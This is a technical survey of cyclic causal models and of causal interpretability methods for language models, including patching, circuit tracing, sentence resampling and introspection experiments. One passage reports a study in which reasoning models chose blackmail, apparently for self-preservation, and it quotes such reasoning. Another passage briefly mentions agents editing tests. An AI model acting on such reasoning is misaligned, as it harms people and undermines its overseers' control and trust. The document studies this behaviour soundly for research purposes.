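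The reaction only moves enzyme between its free and bound forms, so E + C stays at its starting value. That total affects where the reaction settles. The table uses Blom and colleagues' equilibrium formulas and the reaction rates from one of their simulations.

| | Total enzyme 1 | Total enzyme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | S = 0.80, C = 0.36 | S = 0.31, C = 0.36 |
| Hold S at 1 | C = 0.42 | C = 0.83 |
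| Hold E at 1 | S = 0.51, C = 0.36 | S = 0.51, C = 0.36 |

Without an intervention, the starting amount of enzyme affects S but not C. Holding S fixed makes C depend on the starting amount, while holding E fixed makes both S and C independent of it.

Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model with these four variables gives all these results. They hold three of the variables fixed and let the fourth settle, which it does at a value that depends only on the other three and not on the starting amounts. Doing this for each variable in turn determines all four structural equations. But the equations for E and C express the same relation, so the four equations together allow a range of equilibria. None of the equations contains the starting amounts, so they can't determine which equilibrium is the right one. The sorted lists had the same problem. Swapping items never changes which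 numbers are in the list, but equations that describe only the final order don't specify those numbers.

Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models instead, in which each equation comes with a list of the interventions under which it holds. The equation "E + C equals its starting value" holds unless someone intervenes on E or C. An ordinary structural equation is the special case that holds unless someone intervenes on the variable it determines. The new models can also contain laws that hold under every intervention, such as the ideal gas law relating pressure and temperature in a sealed container. A structural causal model would allow someone to set the pressure and temperature to values that violate this law.

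Blom and colleagues prove that such a model exists for every system of differential equations with a unique solution from each starting point. The general proof is less useful in practice because it has a separate constraint for every possible set of intervened variables, though six constraints are enough for the enzyme reaction. The new models also lacked the kind of graphs that make structural causal models easy to read.

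Their objection depends on which interventions we want to describe. If nobody intervenes on the complex C, an ordinary structural causal model of S, E and P gives the right equilibria. This model still has a cycle between S and E, and its equation for E contains the starting amount of enzyme. A model with an unrolled graph also avoids the difficulty, because its variables include the starting amounts.

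## Which parts of a language model can be treated as cyclic

The unrolled graph of a language model has no directed cycle, whether the model processes a prompt, generates a rollout or runs the same layers repeatedly. A cycle appears only when someone merges variables, for example by treating all the hidden states that leave layer 5 as one variable called "layer 5". Geiger and colleagues note that simplifying a causal model generally creates cycles, even when the original had none. Because it is easy to draw a language model with a cycle, the cycle should be judged by whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

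### Merging positions or layers

In a forward pass over "Fido is a", we could merge the positions and keep one variable per layer. Every arrow still goes from a lower layer to a higher one, so there is no cycle. If we merge the layers instead and keep one variable per word, each word gets an arrow to itself, because its state at one layer feeds its state at the next. In a model without a left-to-right mask, "Fido" and "a" also get arrows to each other. These cycles mean only that the model updates each word's state several times.

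When the model writes, merging the positions produces a graph with a cycle, because the top layer affects the probabilities, the probabilities affect the tokens, and the tokens affect the bottom layer. The cycle disappears when the same model reads a supplied text, because its probabilities then don't affect the tokens. A model with latent feedback, such as Turbo Connection, has a downward arrow in both cases, so its merged graph is cyclic even when it reads.

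In this graph, "layer 5" stands for a list of states, one per position. Each trip around the cycle ends at a later position, so the equations still have exactly one solution for a given prompt and set of random numbers, as in the bubble sort example.

Statisticians have studied such merged graphs for time series, and a language model is close to being a time series. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes it as a rule that computes each new token from a limited number of earlier ones, set by the length of the context window. *Identifiability of total effects from abstractions of time series causal graphs* (Assaad, Devijver and colleagues, 2023) calls the merged graph a "summary causal graph". It has one point per series and an arrow from X to Y if X directly influences Y after some delay, possibly zero.

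Assaad and colleagues point out that a cycle in a summary graph comes from simplifying an acyclic graph, so it has a different meaning from a cycle in Bongers and colleagues' theory. In a summary graph, arrows in both directions between X and Y mean that each influences the other at some delay, not that X and Y satisfy a pair of equations at the same moment.

### Four tests

A cycle among merged variables is meaningful if it passes four tests:

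1. Each merged variable keeps one meaning over time. The word "wait" might begin a real check early in a chain of thought and be an empty habit later, in which case counting it as one behaviour would mix two things.
2. Changing either variable at one moment changes the other later. A correlation between them is not enough, since the prompt could affect both.
3. The equations have a solution, or there is an explicit rule for getting from each step to the next. Otherwise the arrows don't determine what will happen.
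4. An intervention on the merged variable matches something that a researcher can do to the model. Switching off layer 5 at every token passes this test. Setting "confidence" to 0.3 doesn't pass until someone specifies which hidden states or words to change.

The wiring diagram of a model that is generating text passes all four tests, though we learn little from it except that token feedback exists. Cycles between behaviours could be more informative, but they are also more likely to fail the tests.

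### An invented example: repetition

Let s be the amount of repetition in the context, from 0 to 1, with recent sentences counting more. Let p be the probability that the next sentence repeats an earlier one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

p = 0.2 + 0.7s
next s = 0.5s + 0.5p.

If the text starts with no repetition, s rises through 0.10, 0.19 and 0.26 and eventually settles at 0.67, where p is also 0.67. These values are averages over many rollouts. In any single rollout the next sentence either repeats or doesn't, so s would move from 0.67 to either 0.83 or 0.33.

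At the settling point, s no longer changes on average, so the second equation becomes s = 0.5s + 0.5p, which simplifies to s = p. Together with p = 0.2 + 0.7s, this gives a cyclic causal model with one solution.

Now suppose a program lowers p to 0.1 by adjusting the model's probabilities before it draws the next sentence. It can do this at every step or only once.

| Steps after the change begins | s if p stays at 0.1 | s if p is 0.1 for one step |
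|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The cyclic model predicts the final value in the middle column, because replacing the equation for p with p = 0.1 gives s = 0.1. It can't represent the one-step change, which makes the text less repetitive for many steps but has no lasting effect on the average. Predicting whether one edited sentence will help for the next page requires the step-by-step equations.

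The example passes the four tests because we chose its variables and equations so that it would. Real repetition loops are harder to describe. In the reasoning models discussed earlier, the probability of repeating rises with each repetition, and some rollouts never escape the loop while others continue normally. The straight line 0.2 + 0.7s has only one settling point, but a realistic model would need a curve with at least two, one for normal writing and one for being stuck.

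### Influence in both directions without a loop

Two variables can influence each other at different times without forming a loop. Suppose A at step 1 affects B at step 2, and B at step 3 affects A at step 4, with no other influences. Merging the steps gives an arrow from A to B and another from B to A, which form a directed cycle. But B at step 2 has no effect on B at step 3, so A at step 1 has no effect on A at step 4.

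For example, suppose a model writes a four-line complaint. If line 1 is angry, line 2 asks for a refund. Only the prompt determines whether line 3 asks for a refund, and if line 3 does, line 4 is angry. A graph that merges the lines into one node for anger and one for refund requests would suggest that anger leads to more anger. However, making line 1 calm would change line 2 but not line 4.

This example passes a careless version of the second test, because changing each variable changes the other. A better version traces a single change from A to B and back to A. The researcher changes A early and measures A later, then repeats the experiment while holding B at the values it would have had without the change. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that returned to A through B.

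In the repetition example, if s is raised by 0.1 at one step, then five steps later it is still 0.044 higher if p can respond, but only 0.003 higher if p stays at its usual values. The difference, 0.041, is the part of the effect that returned to s through p. The complaint example has no such feedback.

Assaad and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every causal relation keeps the same direction and strength over time. If anger always affects refunds in the next line, and refunds always affect anger in the line after, then anger in line 1 can affect anger in line 3 through refunds in line 2. They note that without this assumption, the effect of one series on another has no single value. In the complaint, for example, the effect of anger on refunds is large at line 1 and zero at line 2.

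A language model uses the same weights at every position, but their effects vary with the input. A head may give a word 90% of its attention in one sentence and almost none in the next. An influence of exactly zero is probably rare, though, because later positions can usually attend to all earlier ones. False cycles in real models are therefore more likely to involve a return effect that is too small to matter, and the only way to detect this is to measure the effect's size.

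### What a collapsed graph leaves out

Merging time steps also hides which influence comes first. In the repetition example, s affects p within a step, and p affects s at the next step. The collapsed graph would be the same if p affected s within a step and s affected p at the next. Someone with only records of s and p couldn't tell from that graph whether a correlation within one step came from s affecting p or p affecting s.

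Assaad and colleagues show that keeping the present separate from the past removes this problem. They use a graph with two points per series, one for the current step and one for all earlier steps. This graph is acyclic, and if there are no hidden common causes, researchers can always use it to calculate the effect of a one-time change from records alone. With the fully collapsed graph, they can do this only under certain conditions.

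Researchers can also ask about the effect of one whole series on another, which is closer to holding p at 0.1 throughout. *Identifying Macro Conditional Independencies and Macro Total Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (Ferreira and Assaad, 2024) shows that the do-calculus, the standard set of rules for calculating the effects of interventions from records, also works for these questions in collapsed graphs with cycles. Some of the effects still can't be determined from records alone. For graphs whose merged variables are arbitrary groups rather than time series, *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* (2025) gives a criterion for when records are enough.

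These results matter most to people who have transcripts from a model but cannot run it, since anyone who can run the model can make the change and see what happens. Transcripts may also leave out the system prompt (developer instructions that users don't see), which is a possible hidden common cause.

### Steps of a reasoning trace

A chain of thought may return to an earlier idea several times. If each sentence has its own variable, this is not a cycle, because a sentence can influence only later ones. Sentence 9 can contradict the result in sentence 4, but sentence 4 stays in the text as written.

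Some graphs of a language model's reasoning do contain cycles. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen. They averaged its hidden states over each line of a chain of thought, usually at layer 58 of 64, and sorted these averages into 200 clusters. One cluster contained multiplications, another additions, and another lines with the word "wait". They drew an arrow from each line's cluster to the next line's cluster, and counted a cycle when the path left a cluster and later returned to it.

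On school maths problems, the reasoning model's graphs had about five such cycles per problem, while those of the ordinary model it was built from had few. Cycles were also more common on harder problems.

The arrows show the order of the steps, but not whether one step influences the next. A cook who alternates between chopping and frying would produce the same kind of graph, although the recipe determines both and frying one ingredient doesn't cause the cook to chop the next. Similarly, a maths problem may require a multiplication, an addition and another multiplication. To find out whether the addition influences the second multiplication, a researcher would have to change the addition and let the model continue.

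Longer texts also give a model more chances to return to a cluster. If each line fell into one of 200 clusters at random, a 10-line text would contain a cycle about 17% of the time, and a 30-line text about 88% of the time. Real reasoning isn't random, but reasoning models do write more lines. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that cyclic structure improves reasoning, but a comparison between two models that differ in many other ways is weak evidence for this.

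Other graphs use logical relations instead of order. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) groups a trace into steps and marks the logical relation between each pair of steps as 1, 0 or −1. These relations don't have to follow the order in which the steps were written. A check in step 9 can support a result in step 4, although it can't have caused the model to write that result.

### Looped blocks, tools and other models

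A looped transformer gives the best case for a cyclic equation inside a network. Take the earlier toy block in which one layer adds 3 and the next halves the result. With u for the state after the first layer and v for the state after the second, the settled values satisfy

u = v + 3
v = u/2,

so u is 6 and v is 3. Holding v at 1 in every loop makes u equal 4, as the equations predict.

This cycle passes all four tests, since both variables keep their meaning and a researcher can hold either one fixed. In a real looped model, it applies only to tokens whose states have nearly settled when the loops stop, which excludes models like Ouro whose states keep drifting. With a left-to-right mask, the cycle also stays within each position.

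When a model uses tools, whether there is a cycle depends on what we include in the system. If we include only the model, a tool's output is an outside input. If we also include the tool, we add an arrow from the model's commands to that output, which completes a cycle. For a programming agent, the code affects the test results, and the test results affect the next version of the code. A researcher can break this cycle by returning the same results whatever the agent writes. But if the agent edits the tests, "passed all tests" no longer means the same thing, so the system fails the first test for being treated as cyclic.

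Such a system may never settle. The cycle can still be meaningful if we describe it step by step, but an equilibrium equation would be wrong.

Two models in conversation form a cycle if each one's replies affect the other's. Taking turns is not enough, because one model might adapt to the other's style while the other always writes the same way. Replacing one model's replies with a script shows how much the other depends on them. A researcher should do this for each model, since influence can be very unequal, as in the debates where Claude Haiku changed little and its partners changed more.

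| Object | Variables | Cyclic? | What the cycle means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in one forward pass | Each hidden state | No | There is none |
| A whole rollout, unrolled | Each hidden state, token and random draw | No | There is none |
| Wiring diagram of a model that is writing | One per layer, plus the probabilities and tokens | Yes | Results from the top layer reach the bottom layer at later positions |
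| Wiring diagram of a standard model that is reading | The same | No | There is none |
| Features or behaviours merged over time | For example, repetition and the probability of repeating | Only if a change comes back round | Past behaviour affects later behaviour |
| Reasoning trace | One per sentence | No | There is none |
| Reasoning trace | Clusters of similar lines | Yes, but the arrows show order | The model returned to a similar kind of step |
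| Looped block at its fixed point | The state after each layer in the block | Yes | The states satisfy their equations together |
| Model with tools or another model | The outputs of each, merged over turns | Yes, if each affects the other | Each one's output comes back to it later |

### Does the cycle belong to the system or the description?

On one view, cyclicity is a property of the system, because some machines have parts that feed back into themselves and others don't. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts influence one another, depends on this difference. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* compares a recurrent system with a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for at least four time steps. The feedforward system remembers past states by passing them along a chain of extra parts. According to the theory, only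 the recurrent system is conscious.

On the other view, whether a system is cyclic depends on how it is described, since any feedback that takes time can be drawn without a cycle by giving each moment its own variables. But unrolling a graph this way gives the same part several variables, whereas a feedforward machine built from the unrolled graph would have several parts. *Time consciousness* makes the related point that unfolding a system into such a machine adds layers in space rather than steps in time.

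Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argue against theories that tie consciousness to feedback. For any recurrent network, a feedforward one can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, to any desired accuracy. Experiments on consciousness rely on subjects' reports, which are outputs, so they can't tell the two networks apart. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory which calls only the recurrent network conscious is either false or untestable. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, defend the argument against early critics. They say that integrated information theory separates consciousness from everything measurable, and so undermines the reports of experience it relies on. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply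 that the unfolding argument would rule out too many theories. A giant lookup table could also imitate a person, so the same reasoning would exclude theories in which consciousness depends on how a system processes information. They would also allow evidence from brain activity and first-person experience. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* objects that unfolded networks tend to behave differently from the originals after an intervention. Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, extends the argument to replacements such as lookup tables and concludes that current language models aren't conscious. He exempts systems that keep learning, citing a proof that a fixed feedforward network can't replace a recurrent one whose connections change.

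The unfolding argument excludes measurements of a system's internal workings by design, so it can't show whether a language model contains a cycle. Researchers can measure and change a language model's internals, and two models with the same outputs may respond differently to these changes.

Such an intervention could distinguish Huginn, the looped model described earlier, from an unlooped version of it. With 32 loops, Huginn is equivalent to a 132-layer model, which a programmer could build by making 32 separate copies of the looped block. Apart from rounding, both models compute the same hidden states, and their unrolled graphs are the same. But changing one weight in Huginn's block changes all 32 loops, while changing the same weight in one copy directly changes only that copy's computation.

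This difference between the two models is in how they store their weights. Neither model changes its weights while it runs, and each hidden state has the same causes in both. If the states settle, the same cyclic equation describes them equally well in both models.

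## Interpretability experiments on models with feedback

Researchers designed most of their tools for causal experiments on language models to study a single forward pass, in which the input is fixed. When a model generates text, its output becomes part of its input, so the experimenter has to decide whether to let an intervention change the words that follow.

### Patching and its assumptions

Geiger and colleagues describe activation patching as an interchange intervention, because it sets a variable to the value it would have had with a different input. For example, a researcher might move the saved state for "Felix" into a run on "Fido is a".

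Interchange interventions can test a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. Suppose a researcher thinks the network infers which animal the name suggests and then picks a noun. She can write this as a causal model, name → animal → noun, and match "animal" to the hidden state at position 1 after layer 10. In the causal model, changing the animal from dog to cat changes the noun to "cat". If swapping in the hidden state from the cat name also changes the network's noun to "cat", the hypothesis passes for that pair of names. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which it passes.

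Researchers can also chain these interventions to follow one path through the network, a method called path patching. They patch in the state for "Felix", save one attention head's resulting output, and patch only that output into a new run on "Fido is a". Any change in the prediction must have come through that head.

All of these methods rely on the value that a variable would have had with another input. An acyclic model always has exactly one such value. But in the earlier cyclic example where X and Y support each other, X can be 6 or 0, and no input could determine which value to copy.

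A whole rollout is acyclic when unrolled, so patching is still well defined. But the random draws used to sample tokens are now inputs too, so the researcher has to keep them the same in both runs or average over many draws. The two runs also need matching positions. "Felix is a" and "Fido is a" line up word for word, but in two chains of thought of 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, position 500 may be in the middle of a calculation in one and a check in the other. Setting a layer to the same constant at every position avoids this problem, but it holds the variable fixed throughout the rollout instead of changing it once.

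### Fixed text or new text

Suppose a model has to say whether 91 is prime, and it writes:

1. I'll try dividing by small primes.
2. 91 = 7 × 13.
3. So 91 is not prime.

To find out how much sentence 1 contributed to the answer, a researcher replaces it with "91 is an odd number." If she keeps sentence 2, the model still answers correctly, since the factors are in the text. If she lets the model rewrite everything after sentence 1, it may never find the factors.

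Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model finds the factors in 90% of rollouts after the original sentence 1 and in 30% after the replacement. It always answers correctly if it has found them and answers correctly 20% of the time if it hasn't. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92% with the original sentence and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% with the replacement. The total effect is 48 percentage points, while the direct effect, with the later text held fixed, is zero.

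Deleting sentence 2 gives the opposite pattern. If the text continues with "So 91 is", the chance of a correct answer falls from 100% to 20%. But if the model can write something else after sentence 1, it might still find the factors later in 85% of rollouts, and its overall accuracy would be 88%.

| Change | Drop in correct answers, later text fixed | Drop, later text rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Replace sentence 1 | 0 points | 48 points |
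| Delete sentence 2 | 80 points | 12 points |

The direct effect shows what the model relies on in this particular text, and the total effect shows how the change would alter the model's later behavior. Direct effects take much less compute to measure. The model processes a fixed text instead of generating a new one, so each edit needs only one forward pass. A total effect requires many rollouts, and even with 100 of them, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

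### Attribution graphs

Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, draws a graph of how a model reached one prediction. It replaces the feed-forward parts with transcoders, networks trained to give nearly the same outputs using a few active features that people can often interpret. The nodes in the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the weight of an arrow as the activation of its source feature times that feature's linear influence on the target. For example, a feature with activation 3 and influence 0.5 adds 1.5 to its target.

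The influence is linear only because the method freezes the attention weights and the rescaling of hidden states at their values on this text. A graph can therefore show that information about "Fido" reached the position of "a", but not why an attention head attended to "Fido".

The graph also treats the words as fixed. Earlier tokens appear as inputs without causes, even if the model wrote them. The graph ends at the probabilities for one next token, because randomly drawing a token from them isn't a linear step and the next position has its own probabilities. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 graphs, and connecting them would require adding the random draws.

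In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each step of a chain of thought. They put transcoders into Llama 3.1 8B, traced influences backwards from the output at each step, and kept the parts that accounted for most of the influence. They then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using properties of the graph, such as its density and the number of active features in each layer.

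Each result below is the percentage chance that a method ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| School maths problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but not enough for a reliable checker. To catch 95% of incorrect steps, the classifier would also flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in school maths. Zhao and colleagues also say the method takes too much computation for routine use. They didn't find a general signature of bad reasoning, because the signs of an error differed between tasks. In exploratory tests, they corrected some faulty steps by changing single features, which is better evidence of a cause than the classifier's scores.

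All of this is about a model in which transcoders replace the original parts. Each graph also covers only one step and takes the earlier steps as given, so it can't show why the model wrote them.

Shen and colleagues tried to describe a whole chain of thought with less computation, to detect reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In each sentence, they discard the tokens that the model was nearly certain about. They replace each remaining token, have the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and apply circuit tracing only to the few tokens whose replacement makes the most difference. They report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets. However, they connect the sentences by their order and the similarity of their representations, not by intervening on one and observing another, so the arrows in the resulting graph are causal within sentences but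 not between them.

### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for causal links between sentences written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

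An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations matter most by this test, but it can understate the importance of plans. A plan near the start may make a calculation almost inevitable, yet a model interrupted before the calculation will answer badly however good its plan is.

Bogdan and colleagues instead removed a sentence, had the model write 100 new continuations from that point, and compared the answers with those from continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the removed one, because a continuation that restates the sentence shows little about the effect of removing it. In this test, plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, had larger total effects on the answer than calculations and recalled facts.

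They also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and called them receiver heads. These heads attended most to plans, doubts and checks. The sentences these heads attended to tended to have larger effects on later sentences in the resampling test, but the correlation was only 0.22. A high attention weight doesn't establish an effect, since the values it multiplies may be small or irrelevant.

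To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the probabilities of later tokens changed. Blocking a sentence also changes the hidden states of the sentences just after it, which can in turn affect later ones, so the effect is direct only in that it doesn't pass through new words. The results correlated weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues see this as support for their methods, but a weak correlation is little evidence for or against either method, because direct and total effects can differ greatly even when both are measured perfectly, as with the number 91.

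AttriCoT, from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also keeps the later text fixed. It deletes one unit, such as a sentence in the question or the reasoning, and computes how much less probable each later unit becomes. It then fits the equation

log probability of unit t = c(t) + Σ b(j, t) × present(j), summed over earlier units j,

where present(j) is 1 if unit j is in the text and 0 if it is not. The number b(j, t) is the estimated effect of unit j on unit t. With 150 units, about 150 forward passes are enough to estimate the effects for every pair.

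Deleting one unit at a time can miss a cause. If the text states a fact twice, removing either copy may change nothing, so both would get a score near zero. Deleting pairs of units would reveal the problem, but a linear equation can't represent "at least one of these two". When Wei and colleagues added random pairs, their results improved by at most about 1%.

The AttriCoT paper tests its method with four reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on five sets of problems. It judges a ranking of units by deleting the highest-ranked ones and measuring how far the log probability of later text falls. AttriCoT beat the attention-blocking method in 19 of 20 comparisons, by 3–19% on school maths problems and by smaller margins on logic puzzles. This test favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT estimates the same quantity, the fall in log probability after a deletion.

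The scores also showed that the models depended heavily on the question at the start of a chain of thought, less as they built up their own reasoning, and more again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models go back to the question to check an answer, but they haven't tested this.

### Ideas that return after deletion

A model can write a deleted idea again, as the imagined model did with the factors of 91. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how persistently this happens in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

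Whenever a removed idea reappeared, they resampled again to remove it. A sentence's resilience is the number of removals needed before its idea stops reappearing. They then compared the outcomes of rollouts in which the idea never appeared with the outcomes of rollouts that contained the original sentence.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Removing them entirely had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, while removing plans had larger effects. When Macar and colleagues removed sentences only once, all types looked about equally important, probably because many of the ideas came back.

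The low score for self-preservation applies to written statements. The threat to the model's survival was still in the prompt and could influence the model without appearing in the chain of thought. The high score for plans is also hard to interpret. A rollout without a written plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, so removing the plan everywhere comes close to removing the blackmail itself.

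### Edits that the model would not write

A researcher can also insert her own sentence, but the model might never have written it. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with sentences from the model. They inserted doubts, ethical concerns and warnings about consequences into chains of thought that could lead to blackmail or whistleblowing. The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in other contexts. None of the three kinds changed the outcome much.

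They then sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and picked those that expressed the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and for some meanings they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing.

The immediate effects were more alike. In the blackmail scenario, the plan changed right after 62–65% of the foreign sentences and 67% of the model's own. The models may therefore have reacted to the foreign sentences at first and then returned to their original course.

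Separate evidence suggests that models process their own text differently from other models' text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters the answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Each model's next-token predictions were less uncertain on its own answers than on any other model's. This difference was almost absent in the version of Llama 3.1 70B without assistant training and in assistant models with about 2 billion parameters.

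G. and Lindsey trace part of this to a signal inside the network that reflects how unexpected the latest token was. When they changed this signal, the model's uncertainty changed. An inserted sentence could therefore affect a model partly because it is unexpected, regardless of its content. The same concern applies to the running-total experiment described earlier, where Sinha and colleagues inserted errors that the models had not made.

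Handwritten edits still affect the model, and they are the right thing to test if someone plans to control it by inserting text. But their effects are poor evidence of what happens when the model itself generates an expression of doubt.

### Replaying the same random draws

Resampling compares averages over many rollouts. It can't show how one particular rollout would have continued if a single word had been different, because new random draws would change the text even without an intervention. That requires reusing the same random numbers and changing the word.

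Ravfogel and colleagues and, separately, Chatzi and colleagues do this with the Gumbel-max method. At each position, every vocabulary entry w gets its own random number g(w), drawn from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. The program picks the token with the highest value of

log p(w) + g(w).

This selects each token with probability p(w). After an intervention, the program computes new probabilities but reuses the old random numbers. If nobody saved those numbers, the researcher can draw new ones that are consistent with the original text. Repeating this many times gives a distribution over the texts the same run might have produced with the intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues used such counterfactual texts to show that common ways of editing a model's internals also change parts of the text that the edits weren't meant to affect.

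The method is stable, meaning that an intervention can switch the choice from "dog" to "good" only if it makes "good" more likely relative to "dog". Even then, stability doesn't determine whether the choice switches. Suppose the model gives "dog" 50%, "good" 25% and "pet" 25%, and samples "dog". An intervention rules out "pet" and raises "good" to 50%. Whether this run would still have produced "dog" depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens.

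| Rule for choosing the token | Chance that "dog" stays |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 80% |
| One random number, with stretches of the interval in the order dog, good, pet | 100% |
| One random number, with stretches in the order good, dog, pet | 50% |

All three rules give the right probabilities before and after the intervention and are stable in this example. Sampling from the model can't show which is correct, however many samples we take. A program that generates text does follow a definite rule, and anyone who saved its random numbers can replay the run. But the result may then depend on the order of the vocabulary, and we learn nothing about the model from that order.

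Reusing the random numbers also ties each one to a position in the text. If the changed text has one extra word, every later random number applies to a different point in the sentence. The two texts can then diverge for reasons unrelated to the intervention.

### Separating the words from the cached states

An earlier sentence can influence later ones through the words it leads the model to write, or through its cached keys and values. Replacing the sentence changes both, so to separate their effects, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

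Macar and colleagues used misleading hints to isolate the effect of the words in a chain of thought. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, they took a chain of thought that reached it without mentioning the hint. They cut this text off at different points, placed each beginning after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue it 100 times.

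The program now computed every hidden state without the hint, so any remaining influence had to come through the written reasoning. The hinted answer generally became more common as Macar and colleagues transplanted more sentences, and no single sentence was responsible. The hint also made the word "Wait" 30% less common, so it may have worked partly by discouraging the model from reconsidering. However, they had selected chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer. A long excerpt from such a text would make that answer more likely even if the model had written it without a hint, so the rise overstates the hint's influence.

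Lindsey did the reverse at Anthropic, changing the hidden states but not the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 reads a sentence and is asked for the first word that comes to mind. The experimenter fills in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asks whether the model meant to say it. The model normally answers that it was an accident.

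Lindsey then repeated this while adding a vector that represents "bread" to the hidden states at the earlier sentence. The words stayed the same, but the model disowned "bread" significantly less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. This worked best at layers slightly over halfway through the model. As a control, Lindsey added a vector for an unrelated word, across 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the "bread" vector only after the reply, at the question about intention, had no similar effect.

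The answer therefore depends on stored states from before the reply, but those states need not record what the model intended. The model could be working out afterwards whether "bread" was a likely reply to the sentence, using stored states that now make the sentence seem related to bread. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, which shows that the words were intact, but their associations may still have changed. G. and Lindsey later found that models can report when someone else supplied part of their reply, through a mechanism that becomes active only just before they make that judgement. This suggests that models don't keep a running record of which words were their own.

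In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) altered the cache of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B more directly. They added a vector for a concept such as "death" to layers 21–42 while the program filled the cache for the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Both turns had fixed wording, so the altered cache was the only source of information about the change.

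Without an explanation, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a text explaining how later tokens can read earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The probability hardly changed for simple factual questions, but it changed by up to 25.8 points for questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several set-ups, it changed more for these questions than for the question about injection. Some of the effect may therefore come from general uncertainty.

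Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. They read the answer from a layer just below the top, where the signal was strongest. In the best set-up, the choice contained 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. The choice was almost always right for "programming" and never for "cats" or "bread". This is good evidence that content can pass through the cache without appearing in the text, but it doesn't show that the model recognised an intervention. The injected concept may simply have persisted and influenced the choice, and in the set-up where the model identified concepts best, it detected injections no better than chance.

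The effect of prompting also varies between models. The same explanatory text helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, describes the same work and argues that it contradicts the common belief that language models keep no state between tokens. The cache is such a state, although recomputing it from the text would have erased the injected concept.

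*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats Lindsey's related test of whether models can detect injected concepts, using 821 concepts and two larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections and Llama up to 32%. The models reported no injections in 80 runs without one. They were much worse at naming the concept, and 75% of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

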